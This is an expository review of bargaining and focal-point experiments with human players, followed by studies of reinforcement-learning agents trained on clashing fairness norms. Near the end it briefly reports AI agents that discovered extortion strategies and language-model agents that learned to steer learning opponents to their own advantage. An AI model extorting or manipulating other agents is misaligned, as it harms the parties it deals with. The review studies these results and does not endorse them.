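*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews this experiment and reports that disagreement was more frequent without common knowledge. That is true only of the two conditions in which the $5 player knew both prizes. In the other two, disagreement was slightly less frequent without common knowledge. Uncertainty about the opponent's knowledge seems to have made disagreement more likely when one side had a reason to ask for more than half, but little or no more likely otherwise.

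Where information was not common knowledge, informed $5 players got better deals than uninformed ones but reached agreement less often. Roth reports that the two effects cancelled out. The informed players weren't simply unrealistic, since their average payoff, counting disagreements as zero, was about the same as that of $5 players who didn't know both prizes. The $20 players' average payoff was lower when the $5 player knew both prizes.

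### A history of getting one's way

If information about prizes works by changing what players expect of each other, changing their expectations directly should have a similar effect. Roth and Schoumaker begin by imagining someone who has bargained many times and always received 80% of the money because, unknown to them, every opponent was working for the experimenter. You must now bargain with this person, and both of you know their record. They have good reason to expect 80% again, so asking for more than 20% is risky, even though the rules don't favour them.

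The experiment used a lottery game without messages, with prizes of $40 and $10. It had two stages, as in Crawford's model, but backing down after a clash carried no penalty. Repeating a demand is worth the risk as long as the chance that the other side also repeats is below

(sum of the two demands − 100) / own demand.

For example, if the $40 player asks for 50 and the $10 player asks for 80, the limit is 30/50, or 60%, for the $40 player and 30/80, or 37.5%, for the $10 player. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that rational players both expect the one with the lower limit to give way. Here the $10 player would give way, leading to a 50–50 split.

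Thirty students played 25 games each. In the first 15 games, two groups of ten unknowingly played against a computer program. The program in the 20–80 group taught players to expect equal money: it held out for 75 to 80 tickets against $40 players and gave way to $10 players. The program in the 50–50 group taught them to expect equal tickets: it held out for 45 to 50 against $10 players and accepted 50 from $40 players. The third group, the control, played against each other from the start. In the last ten games, everyone played against members of their own group, and each player saw how the opponent had behaved in games 11 to 15. (The experimenters had told the players that all their opponents were people. According to the *Nash Bargaining* slides, Roth would now hesitate to use such a deception.)

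When the players reached a deal, the $40 player got 27 tickets on average in the 20–80 group, 50 in the 50–50 group and 43 in the control group. These differences did not fade over the ten games, although the rules and prizes were the same for everyone. Harsanyi's argument cannot explain this result, because it derives each side's expectations from the game alone.

Shared experience did less to prevent impasse. Nine of the 50 games in each trained group ended without agreement, against 15 of 50 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the published game-by-game results, two of the control group's five $40 players failed to agree in 11 of their 20 games, while the other three failed in 4 of 30. With so few people, this only hints that a group's impasse rate may depend heavily on a few unusually firm members.

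### Roth's model of two focal points

In *Toward a Focal-Point Theory of Bargaining* (1985), Roth proposed an explanation for the disagreements. According to Crawford's lectures, the model limits each player in the Nash demand game to two demands, one for each focal point, and assumes that the players randomise between them.

With prizes of $20 and $5, the $20 player asks for either 50 or 20 tickets, and the $5 player asks for either 50 or 80. As in the earlier example with demands of 40 and 60, each player's two demands must earn the same on average, so the $5 player must ask for 80 in 60% of games and the $20 player must ask for 50 in 37.5%. The demands clash when both players make their larger demand, which happens in 60% × 37.5%, or 22.5%, of games.

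Now let d be the distance between the focal points, meaning the number of tickets by which equal money departs from 50–50. The same calculation gives an impasse rate of

d² / (50 × (50 + d)).

The rate is zero when the prizes are equal and rises faster than the distance. It also depends on what happens to the tickets left unclaimed when both players choose their smaller demand. If the players share those tickets equally, as in Dutta's version of Crawford's game, giving way is more attractive and the rate falls to d² / (10,000 − d²).

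| Prizes | Equal-money split | Distance (d) | Impasse rate if unclaimed tickets are lost | Impasse rate if players share them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7.50 and $5 | 40–60 | 10 | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| $15 and $5 | 25–75 | 25 | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| $20 and $5 | 20–80 | 30 | 22.5% | 9.9% |
| $45 and $5 | 10–90 | 40 | 35.6% | 19.0% |

Every version predicts more disagreement as the focal points move apart, but a detail of the rules can halve the predicted rate.

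Crawford considers the model's disagreement rates close to those in the experiments, and on average they are. In the four conditions where the $5 player knew both prizes, the disagreement rate averaged about 24%, near the 22.5% in the table. The equilibrium also gives the $5 player an average of 50 tickets, the same as an equal split of the tickets would. This fits the finding that informed $5 players did no better overall than uninformed ones.

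The model fits individual conditions less well. It predicts the same disagreement rate for all four of those conditions, but the observed rates ran from 17% to 33%. Disagreement was highest when players were unsure what their opponent knew, and the model leaves out this doubt because it assumes both players are fully informed. When 50–50 is the only focal point, the players have no second demand to randomise with, so the model predicts no disagreement, but the experiment found rates between 8% and 20%.

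There is also evidence that people can face two focal points and still nearly always agree. In a follow-up by Roth and Malouf, players divided chips worth cash, with no lottery. In one of the four conditions, a chip was worth 1 cent to one player and 3 cents to the other, and both knew it. Deals in that condition averaged roughly halfway between equal chips and equal money. Only 7 of the 184 games in the whole experiment ended in disagreement, and the rate did not differ significantly between conditions. In an earlier study by Nydegger and Owen, ten pairs bargained face to face over chips worth 1 cent to one player and 2 cents to the other, and all ten agreed on equal money. Roth and Malouf suspected that their own players' deals varied so much more partly because the players bargained anonymously through computer terminals.

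Crawford reports that the model did not fully explain how disagreement varied in a more comprehensive experiment that Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker ran in 1988. Camerer, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Using Machine Learning to understand Bargaining Experiments* that the same work showed most agreements came just before the deadline. This gives some support to treating a long negotiation as a single pair of final demands, even if Roth's two-demand version of that game is too simple.

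The model's account of firmness is also psychologically implausible. A player's firmness depends on the opponent's payoffs and not on their own, and neither player has a positive reason to randomise at the required rates. The idea that disagreements are failures to coordinate on one of two norms does not depend on this account, and it is better supported than the model's percentages.

### Fairness or self-interest

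Roth's players may have resented getting less than their opponent without minding getting more. This would explain why the second focal point appeared only when the $5 player knew both prizes. It would also explain the result with chips, since nobody has a reason to care about equal numbers of chips whose value to the other side is unknown. On these points, a one-sided preference for equality and Roth's focal points make the same predictions. A general wish to be fair doesn't fit the results, because a $20 player who wanted equal money would have revealed their prize and offered the other side more than half of the tickets. Most $20 players who alone knew both prizes hid theirs.

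Another explanation is that each side picks the norm that serves it best. The $20 players argued for equal tickets and the $5 players for equal money, and we cannot tell from the experiments whether they believed their arguments. There is some evidence against one version of this explanation, in which people sincerely overestimate how much their favourite norm entitles them to. Players who made that mistake should have lost more through disagreements than they gained through better deals, but the informed $5 players broke even. Players may still have chosen a convenient norm deliberately, which is compatible with Roth's model, where norms matter because they make a demand credible.

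Roth's explanation of the 33% rate has a similar rival. In the experiment in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, high-cost sellers were more likely to accept an offer if the buyer did not know their costs. Sellers apparently judged an unfair offer less harshly when the buyer could not have known it was unfair. A $5 player who suspects the opponent knows both prizes might therefore reject 50–50 out of anger at being cheated, without any calculation about bluffs. Either motive would produce the same disagreement in Roth and Murnighan's design.

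Roth and Schoumaker's experiment comes closest to separating expectations from preferences. All three groups had the same prizes and the same information, so a fixed taste for equality cannot explain why the $40 players got 27 tickets in one group and 50 in another. The result is not conclusive, because players who get their way for fifteen games may change their view of what is fair as well as what they expect. Isoni and colleagues raise this problem about precedents in general, which is one reason they prefer to study cues unrelated to payoffs.

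## Tacit division games: when shared cues stop working

Unlike Roth's players, who could write to each other, two people who cannot communicate have to settle on a division using whatever both of them can see. Schelling expected that they often would, because he thought a rational player would accept the smaller share when a cue suggested it, provided that the sacrifice was small compared with the loss from not agreeing. Later experiments support him when the two sides want the same thing, but when their interests conflict, a shared cue prevents far fewer clashes and can cause some.

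### Aces and a second idea of one's share

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1992), in *An experimental investigation of focal points in coordination and bargaining*, had pairs of players divide £10 in a version of the Nash demand game. Each player received four cards at random from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and any other combination was worthless. Unless one player held all the aces, the two had to pool their cards to earn anything. A player with three aces therefore had no more bargaining power than a player with one. But players might still divide the money in proportion to their aces, £7.50 to £2.50, instead of taking £5 each.

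According to the review by Isoni and colleagues, 95% of players asked for £5 when each side held two aces. Of the players with one ace, 48% asked for £5 and 33% for £2.50. Of those with three aces, 52% asked for £5, 24% for £6 and only 12% for £7.50.

With two aces each, both players ask for £5 in 90% of pairs, so at most 10% of pairs can clash. With three aces against one, one player asks for £6 or £7.50 and the other asks for £5 in 17% of pairs (36% × 48%). The true rate of clashes may be higher, because some players ask for other amounts.

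Both sides would have done better to ignore the aces. A player with three aces could expect at least £4.05 on average from asking for £5, compared with at most £3.90 from asking for £7.50. A player with one ace could expect at least £2.60 from asking for £5, while asking for £2.50 could earn at most £2.50. Like the prizes in Roth's experiments, the aces provided a second basis for dividing the money, which only some players used.

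### Ten cents

In the card game, an equal split was a rival cue to the aces. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested a cue without that rival. Two players chose X or Y at the same time. If they chose the same letter, both earned money; otherwise neither did. When every match paid each player $5, 76% chose X, the more prominent letter, so two players drawn at random would match 64% of the time.

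In the next version, a match on X paid $5 to player A and $5.10 to player B, and a match on Y paid the reverse. The matching rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected if both players chose at random. It was 46% when the larger payoff was $6 and 47% when it was $10.

There are two ways to fail in this game. Both players may hold out for their own favourite letter, or both may give way and choose the other's. Crawford (2008), in *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking*, lists the choices by role, which makes it possible to work out how often each would happen:

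| Larger payoff | Players match | Both hold out | Both give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.10 | 38% | 6% | 56% |
| $6 | 46% | 41% | 13% |
| $10 | 47% | 38% | 14% |

Only pairs in which both players hold out for the larger payoff have made incompatible demands. In the ten-cent game, most failures came from each player choosing the option that paid the other more. In a demand game, the same choices would have produced a deal with ten cents left over. The fall to 38% therefore shows that players stopped relying on the label, but it is weak evidence of how often demands clash. The rows for $6 and $10 are more worrying. In those games, about four pairs in ten would get nothing because each side wanted the larger payoff.

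The effect does not depend on the dullness of the letters X and Y. In an unpaid pilot in Chicago, players chose between the Sears Tower and a little-known building across the street. With equal payoffs, 90% chose the Sears Tower. When one side stood to get 101 and the other 100, about 60% did, and the matching rate fell from 82% to 52%. (Larger stakes did not restore the effect of the label in a later experiment by Parravano and Poulsen.)

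### Thinking a few steps ahead

Crawford and his co-authors explain the pattern with level-k reasoning, a model in which each player reasons only a limited number of steps about what the other will do. A level-0 player acts on instinct. A level-1 player assumes that the other is at level 0 and chooses the best reply. A level-2 player assumes that the other is at level 1 and does the same, and so on. Few if any real players are at level 0, so that level matters mainly as what level-1 players assume about their opponents.

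In the X–Y games, the model's level-0 player follows the label if the payoffs are equal. If they differ, it leans slightly towards its own larger payoff, whatever the size of the difference. Suppose it chooses the larger payoff 52% of the time. In the ten-cent game, a level-1 player then expects to earn 0.52 × $5, or $2.60, by giving way and 0.48 × $5.10, or about $2.45, by holding out. Level 1 therefore gives way, and level 2 holds out because it expects level 1 to do so.

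With a larger payoff of $6, holding out is worth 0.48 × $6, or $2.88, to the level-1 player, so level 1 now holds out and level 2 gives way. In both games, two players match only if they are at different levels. Crawford assumes that 70% of players are at level 1 and 30% at level 2, in line with most earlier estimates. The matching rate is therefore 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. In 49% of pairs, both players are at level 1, so both give way when the payoffs differ by ten cents and both hold out when they differ by a dollar.

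The model thus accounts for both the switch from politeness to insistence and the low matching rate, but only if the instinctive lean is between 50.5% and 54.5%. Crawford and his co-authors had no independent measurement showing that it falls in this range.

People's own explanations provide better evidence. In *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, van Elten and Penczynski (2019) repeated the games with 142 students in teams of two. Each student proposed a choice and wrote a message to persuade their teammate, and the computer later picked one member's final decision at random. Students had a reason to explain their thinking because the message was their only way to influence their teammate. The matching rates in the X–Y games were similar to the original ones. When payoffs were equal, students often looked for a rule that both teams could follow, which economists call team reasoning.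 When payoffs differed, the great majority of messages started from the payoffs, and most students assumed that an instinctive player would choose the option with the larger payoff for themselves. In the ten-cent game, where the difference came to 4 euro cents, one student wrote that "for 4ct one can also give in". The student expected the other team to think so too and therefore proposed to hold out, which is almost exactly level-2 reasoning as defined in the model.

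Level-k reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden gave players three options that paid 10 and 9, 9 and 10, or 9 and 9. The equal option is no better for either player than the other two, and the model predicts that nobody above level 0 will choose it, but 69% did. When the third option paid 9 and 8, which was still unique but no longer equal, fewer than 6% chose it. Equality evidently still attracts many players even when it reduces the total payout.

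Some cues also work when payoffs are unequal. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues, a match gave one player 600 points and the other 200. The outcome that favoured the row player occurred in 19% of games. This rose to 62% when both players knew that the row player chose first, even though the other player could not see the choice. Isoni and colleagues suggest that a cue may settle a conflict more easily if it singles out a person rather than an option, but they leave this open.

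### Discs on a table

Real negotiators rarely know exactly what a deal is worth to the other side. If a shared cue stops working because players can see that their interests conflict, hiding the payoffs might restore it. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017) tested this with 118 students in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*. Two players saw a grid with two discs, each worth money, and each player claimed the discs they wanted. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. On some boards, each player had a different disc nearer to them, which suggested that each should take the nearer one. On other boards, both discs were equally far from both players. Each student made choices on thirty boards without learning any results along the way.

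A disc could be worth different amounts to the two players. If both valued the same disc more, their interests conflicted. If each valued a different one, they could both have their favourite. Sometimes the students saw all the values, sometimes only their own, and sometimes they knew the two possible values but not which disc had which. The rates at which their claims would clash follow from the published coordination rates:

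| What players knew | Disc values | Clashes, one disc near each player | Clashes, discs equally far |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values, no conflict | £10 and £10 | 20% | 52% |
| All values, conflict | £10 and £11 | 42% | 53% |
| All values, conflict | £5 and £16 | 48% | 53% |
| Only their own values | £10 and £11 | 48% | 52% |
| Only their own values | £5 and £16 | 49% | 53% |
| Neither side's values | £10 and £11 | 36% | 50% |
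| Neither side's values | £5 and £16 | 38% | 54% |

A difference of £1 raised the clash rate from 20% to 42%, even with a clear spatial cue. Hiding the other side's values made coordination slightly worse, because most players took the disc that was worth more to them. With values of £5 and £16, they did so in 82% of their single-disc claims. If both players follow this rule, they clash half the time and average £8 each, whereas if both take the near disc, they never clash and average £10.50.

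When neither side's values were visible, the players had only position to guide them, as in the game with equal values. Even so, about one player in five claimed the far disc, compared with one in eleven when the values were equal. Isoni and colleagues had predicted no difference, and they offer two explanations after the fact. The possibility of a conflict alone may weaken the players' sense of acting as a team, and a more complicated game may make them fall back on simpler, self-centred reasoning.

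A cue can also make clashes more likely when the players' interests don't conflict. In one version of the £10 and £11 game, each player's better disc was the one near the other player, and both knew it. They clashed in 44% of encounters, compared with 34% when the discs were equally far from both. The obvious solution was for each player to take the disc they valued more, but closeness favored the other one.

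Isoni, Sugden and Zheng later tested whether players had difficulty because they envied the larger share or because they were in conflict over who would get it. In their "pizza night" game, both possible agreements give the larger payoff to the same player, which removes the conflict. Players agreed more often than in games with conflict, even when the payoffs were as unequal as 17 and 4, though less often than with equal payoffs. Conflict and inequality both made agreement less likely, but conflict had the larger effect.

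These were two-disc games, in which somebody had to take the smaller disc. A 2013 experiment also used boards with four and eight discs. Players agreed substantially more often when the position of the discs suggested a division, and they could reduce the risk of a clash by leaving discs near the middle unclaimed. Spatial cues therefore still help in games with more discs, perhaps partly because a cautious player can give up a little instead of everything.

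In 2014, the same researchers let players bargain for 90 seconds with both sides' claims visible. According to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017), in many matches both players claimed the most valuable disc until one withdrew just before time ran out. In one layout with the more valuable discs on one side, the player on that side earned 10% more on average over 72 matches. Players mainly tried to leave no disc unclaimed, and then to keep the shares as equal as possible. When an equal division was impossible, position influenced who got the larger share. So when players could see each other's claims and withdraw their own, the cue affected the terms of a deal more than whether they reached one.

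### Conventions that a group learns

The cues so far came from the experimenters' layout. People can also learn from experience what to expect, as Roth and Schoumaker's players did. Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, tested whether such conventions last. Their players made simultaneous demands for lottery tickets like Roth's, with a prize of $10. The possible deals were lopsided: player 1 could get up to 10 tickets and player 2 up to 5. Four well-known solutions then recommend different deals:

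| Solution | Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | Both get the same | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Both get the same fraction of their maximum | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Nash | Largest product of gains | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| Utilitarian | Largest total | 9.9 | 2.1 |

Players first had ten practice games against computer opponents, whose demands gradually approached one of the four solutions. They then played 40 games against each other in groups of twelve, changing partners and roles. The screen showed the latest demands of all potential partners. The limit was blurred, as in Nash's version of the game.

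The training worked at first, though least well for the utilitarian solution. Groups trained on equal gains or the utilitarian solution later moved away from the solution they had learned. In the five equal-gains groups with the most detailed display, typical demands went from about 4.8 tickets for player 1 and 3.8 for player 2 at the start of real play to 6.7 and 3.5 by the end. Groups trained on the Nash solution hardly moved, and those trained on Kalai–Smorodinsky drifted a little towards Nash.

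The drift follows the players' incentives. Early in real play, a typical player in an equal-gains group could gain about 0.6 of a ticket, or 6 cents, by changing their demand. By the end, they could gain only about a tenth of a cent. In most groups, the display helped players find their best reply, which could have encouraged them to optimise, but five further equal-gains groups drifted in much the same way without that help.

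A convention therefore lasted only if it was close to an equilibrium. But the rules allowed twelve exact equilibria, with player 1 asking for between 6.3 and 9.3 tickets, and the groups did not all end at the same one. After 40 games, the groups' demands still reflected their training. Player 1's typical demand was between 6.4 and 7.2 tickets in the equal-gains groups with the detailed display, and between 8.0 and 8.6 in the three Nash groups.

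The players' sense of fairness had changed with their behaviour. In a questionnaire afterwards, the median demand that a group called fair was close to the demand it had ended up making. Binmore and colleagues take this as a hint about where fairness norms come from. Two groups with different histories may therefore each regard their own habit as the fair one.

As in Roth and Schoumaker's experiment, nobody met a player from a differently trained group, so the study did not test what happens when two such conventions meet. Judging by the final demands, a player 1 from a Nash group would ask for 8.3 tickets and a player 2 from an equal-gains group would ask for 3.5. These demands fall just outside the blurred limit, so both players would get nothing. If player 1 came from the equal-gains group and player 2 from the Nash group, they would ask for 6.7 and 3.0, which are compatible and leave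 some tickets unclaimed. Players might soon adjust if they could watch a mixed population's demands, but they would have no chance to do so in a single encounter.

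## Reinforcement learners trained on different fairness norms

Binmore and colleagues taught groups of people different conventions but never paired people from different groups. In 2021, Stastny and colleagues made such pairings with reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error to earn more reward. Earlier researchers had let these programs negotiate, but not with partners from a separate training run, so this was the first direct cross-play test of clashing fairness norms.

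The result is dated as evidence about AI systems. In the simplest game, some of the agents were only a handful of probabilities, and the others were small neural networks that had learned a single game from scratch. None of them could talk. Their failure rates are no guide to how often a present-day negotiating system would fail. But the experiment cleanly isolates one cause of failure. Unlike many of Roth's players, each agent knew the other's rewards in full, so ignorance of the stakes cannot explain why they clashed.

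### Two fair answers to one game

The central game is an unequal version of Battle of the Sexes. Two players each choose a concert, Bach or Stravinsky, at the same moment, and earn something only if they choose the same one (player 1's payoff comes first):

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

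Under the utilitarian norm, which adds the payoffs, Bach is better by 5 to 4. Under the egalitarian norm, which counts only the worse-off player's payoff, Stravinsky is better by 2 to 1. Nash's rule maximises the product of the payoffs. The product is 4 for either concert but 4.5 if both players follow the same coin toss, which gives them average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, so the rule selects the coin toss.

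All three norms are impartial, which rules out some outcomes even in unequal games. Given a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), an agent following any impartial norm would not choose the second. But impartiality often leaves more than one acceptable outcome, and separately trained agents may then follow norms that lead them to choose different ones. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

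Suppose player 1's developer trains for the largest total and player 2's developer trains for equality. Player 1 always chooses Bach, player 2 always chooses Stravinsky, and both get zero. If the developers swap norms, player 1 chooses Stravinsky, player 2 chooses Bach, and both again get zero. Only the first case is a clash of demands, because each side insists on its own favourite. In the second, each side chooses the other's favourite, as most players did in the ten-cent game. The concert game therefore exaggerates how often different norms produce incompatible demands.

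### Two ways of learning to cooperate

Ordinary reinforcement learners tend to end up defecting in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because each adjusts its behaviour as if the other's would stay the same. In learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), a method from 2018, the agent estimates before each adjustment how the change will affect what its opponent learns next, and how that will affect its own payoff. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), LOLA's developers were surprised when it rediscovered tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and defecting only after the other side has defected. LOLA has no built-in fairness norm, so the agreement it settles on can differ from one training run to the next.

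The second method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, does need a norm. The agent learns one policy for cooperating and another for punishing. During play, it compares the opponent's payoff with what the opponent would have earned by cooperating, and punishes the opponent if the excess is too large. In the original 2017 version, cooperation meant maximising the total payoff. Stastny and colleagues let the developer choose any norm and tested two, the largest total payoff and the total minus a penalty for unequal payoffs. In the concert game, the second norm leads to Stravinsky.

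Agents trained with each method played four games. The two simple ones were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the repeated concert game. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. An agent gains 1 for any coin it picks up and loses 2 for each coin of its own colour that the other takes, so both do best by leaving each other's coins alone.

The fourth game is a bargaining version of the Coin Game, with two kinds of coin. The agents can collect a Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and one of them gains more from it than the other. Only the agent whose colour matches a Disagreement coin can collect it. The agents get the largest total reward by always going for Cooperation coins, but a norm that penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged agent occasionally take a Disagreement coin.

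The researchers scored each pair of agents by every norm in use and kept the highest score, so that they could compare the games without favouring one norm. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the result was the best possible under at least one norm. In the concert game, always meeting at Bach and always meeting at Stravinsky both score 1, so the score doesn't show which player got the better terms.

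### How often the agents failed to match

An earlier working draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, 2021), gives the average payoffs in the concert game over 40 training runs, which are enough to calculate the failure rate. Player 1's payoff plus twice player 2's is 6 when the players choose the same concert, whichever it is, and 0 when they don't. Dividing the average of this sum by 6 gives the share of rounds in which they matched, and subtracting that share from 1 gives the failure rate.

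| Agents | Player 1 | Player 2 | Rounds without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same training run | 2.69 | 1.34 | 10% |
| LOLA, separate runs | 1.30 | 0.70 | 55% |
| Tit-for-tat, both largest total, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 | under 1% |
| Tit-for-tat, both largest total, separate runs | 3.87 | 0.97 | 3% |
| Tit-for-tat, both equality, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat, both equality, separate runs | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
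| Tit-for-tat, different norms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

Separately trained LOLA agents did slightly worse than two players who each choose by coin toss and so fail to match half the time. Most runs had settled on always Bach, always Stravinsky or alternating between the two. These are the best outcomes under the utilitarian norm, the equality norm and Nash's rule, although LOLA had no information about these norms. Agents can therefore end up with conflicting norms that no developer chose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the same outcome is best under all these norms, separately trained LOLA agents always cooperated.

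For the tit-for-tat agents, sharing a norm was almost enough. The experiment made this easier than it would be in practice, because some utilitarian runs learned to meet at Stravinsky and the researchers discarded them. A developer might not notice that an agent had learned a different norm from the intended one. The researchers also chose their training settings by performance in self-play, which cannot reveal a clash between norms. (In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), the language model Claude 2 excelled at reaching agreement with itself but dropped in the ranking when it faced other models.)

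In the bargaining version of the Coin Game, two tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 when both maximised the total and 0.95 when both penalised inequality. When their norms differed, they scored 0.12 or 0.92 depending on which agent had which norm, an average of 0.52.

Stastny and colleagues observed that these agents sometimes mistook an opponent's impartial norm for defection and punished it. This probably explains the difference between the seatings. If the disadvantaged agent follows the equality norm, it takes a Disagreement coin as compensation, and a partner that maximises the total treats this as defection. If the norms are swapped, the disadvantaged agent never asks for compensation, so its partner has nothing to punish. An evaluator who tried only one seating could have missed the problem.

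The LOLA agents were a weak test in this game because nearly all of them learned roughly the same egalitarian agreement. The researchers therefore had to base the "different norms" label on small differences.

### Agents that accept several norms

The tit-for-tat agents failed in opposite ways in the two bargaining games. In the concert game, they did not count a mismatch as defection, so they did not respond to it and kept getting zero. In the coin game, they punished an opponent for following a different but defensible norm.

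Stastny and colleagues therefore built norm-adaptive agents, which accept a set of norms instead of just one. Such an agent starts with one norm from its set and draws again if it sees that its opponent is following a different norm. It punishes only behaviour that it classes as real defection. When two agents accept the same two norms and draw them with equal probability, each new draw has an even chance of ending the mismatch, so they go through one mismatched stretch on average before they agree. A larger set would slow the search, unless the agent favoured the norms its opponent was likely to hold.

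In the concert game, these agents failed only when their sets shared no norm. In the bargaining Coin Game, one flexible agent was enough to prevent most of the loss. The pairing that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 when the equality agent also accepted the largest total, and 0.91 when the largest-total agent also accepted equality. But both norms came from a list the researchers had written, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could recognise an unfamiliar one.

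### The price of flexibility

The working draft by Stastny and colleagues shows the cost in a simpler procedure. Before the concert game, both agents announce which norms they accept. If the sets overlap, the agents follow a norm drawn at random from the overlap. Otherwise, each follows its own favourite. A firm agent accepts only its favourite norm, and a flexible agent accepts both:

| | Player 2 is firm (equality) | Player 2 is flexible |
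|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is firm (largest total)** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 is flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

A flexible agent always ends up accepting a firm agent's terms. Two flexible agents do well together, but each would do better by becoming firm if the other stayed flexible. This is the same temptation as in the commitment models, except that the agents commit to norms instead of shares.

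Each player does better by being firm only if the other has less than a one-third chance of being firm. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each is firm one time in three, so they reach an impasse in 11% of encounters. But developers have to guess how likely the opposing agent is to be firm. If two developers both expect mostly flexible opponents, both build firm agents, and those agents get nothing when they negotiate with each other.

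Players who want the same thing lose nothing by being flexible, as when both would earn 1 from either concert. When their interests differ, the random draw also creates a new dispute, because each side prefers different odds.

### Whether the tradeoff is general

Stastny and colleagues argue that the tradeoff does not depend on their particular algorithm. If always meeting at Bach is an equilibrium, player 2 cannot gain by holding out for Stravinsky, so player 1 must respond to holding out in a way that leaves player 2 with a payoff of no more than 1. Likewise, if always meeting at Stravinsky is an equilibrium, player 2 must keep player 1's payoff at or below 2 when player 1 insists on Bach.

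When these two enforcers meet, they can get at most 2 and 1. By the earlier formula, they match in at most (2 + 2 × 1)/6, or two thirds, of the rounds, so they fail to match in at least one third. A player who let the other side earn more than this would reward it for holding out. Communication does not remove the limit. A coin toss could settle such disputes, but only if both players accepted it.

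Stastny and colleagues state the limit for both seatings but prove it only for the one in which each side enforces the norm that favours it. In the other seating, player 1 starts at Stravinsky for the sake of equality and can switch to Bach as soon as player 2 offers it. This gives player 2 no reason to hold out, since player 2 earns less at Bach. So the tradeoff holds in general when norms bring the two sides into conflict, but not every time their norms differ.

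One third is also the best case. If each side punishes forever after the first departure from its norm, player 1 stays at Bach, player 2 stays at Stravinsky, and both get zero from then on.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already suggested a way to avoid that collapse. An agent should accept a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also gets less than it would from the deal the agent considers fair. In Yudkowsky's example, the fair outcome is 12 each and failure gives 8 each. The agent should refuse a deal that gives it 11 and the other side 13, since accepting would reward the other side for having a convenient idea of fairness. It can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side, because the other side would have received 12 from the fair deal.

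In the concert game, player 1 considers 4 and 1 fair, so it accepts less than 4 only if player 2 gets less than 1. Player 2 considers 2 and 2 fair and accepts less than 2 only if player 1 gets less than 2. They can therefore agree on anything just below 2 and 1. A commenter on the post proposed going all the way to the limit, so that each side gets exactly what the other considers its fair share. That is the same point, 2 and 1, that Stastny and colleagues' argument leads to. Another commenter objected that each side would then earn the same whether it treated the other well or badly, so even a little noise or spite could upset the deal. A small extra penalty for unfairness fixes this, at the cost of a few more failed rounds. (*Cooperative Oracles* generalises the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes that it does not regard as exploitation.)

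This is better than losing everything, and neither developer gains by training an agent on a self-serving norm. But the agents must be able to recognise and carry out intermediate deals, which the 2021 agents could not do.

### Later attempts to have both

Some later algorithms try to combine flexibility with protection against exploitation. The algorithm in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) adapts to several classes of opponent, but switches to a policy that enforces a fair outcome when it detects evidence of exploitation. Somebody still has to define "fair", and two such agents with different definitions could each treat the other as an exploiter.

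*Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (2024) tests whether a player can gain by abandoning a learning algorithm that its opponent still uses. It finds that a player can gain by abandoning regret matching, a standard method, and proposes punishing any opponent that departs from the prescribed algorithm. This remedy has a similar difficulty, because an agent from a developer who had never agreed to that algorithm would look like a deviator from the start.

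An agent can also learn only so much about its opponent during play. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) argues that no learning algorithm can reliably cooperate with every partner that adapts. For example, if a partner never forgives a first offence, the learner can find out what counts as an offence only by committing one, after which the partner will no longer cooperate. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) points out that many of the usual measures of a learner's mistakes assume an early move stops mattering after a fixed number of rounds, whereas in a repeated game it can change the opponent's behaviour for much longer.

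Agents that were not given a list of norms have also learned to exploit others. *AI Finds A Way* recounts that M-FOS, a successor to LOLA, discovered extortion strategies by itself. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents learned to steer opponents that were still learning. In one repeated game, the steering agent's payoff averaged 2.98 per step, while its opponent's averaged 1.01. This result shows that a firm or manipulative agent can benefit when another agent is willing to adapt. It doesn't measure how much norm-adaptive agents lose, because these opponents were not choosing between fairness norms.

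A firm negotiator can earn more overall despite losing some deals. In the bargaining games of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), other players often rejected the trades that Bayesian agents proposed, yet those agents captured the most surplus. Developers who select agents by average earnings may therefore favour those whose offers are rejected most often.

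Reasoning about the opponent does not determine which agreement to choose, either. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) studies language-model agents in five repeated games, including a version of the concert game. Its theory predicts that suitable agents will reach a particular cooperative equilibrium once something makes it easier to choose among the equilibria.

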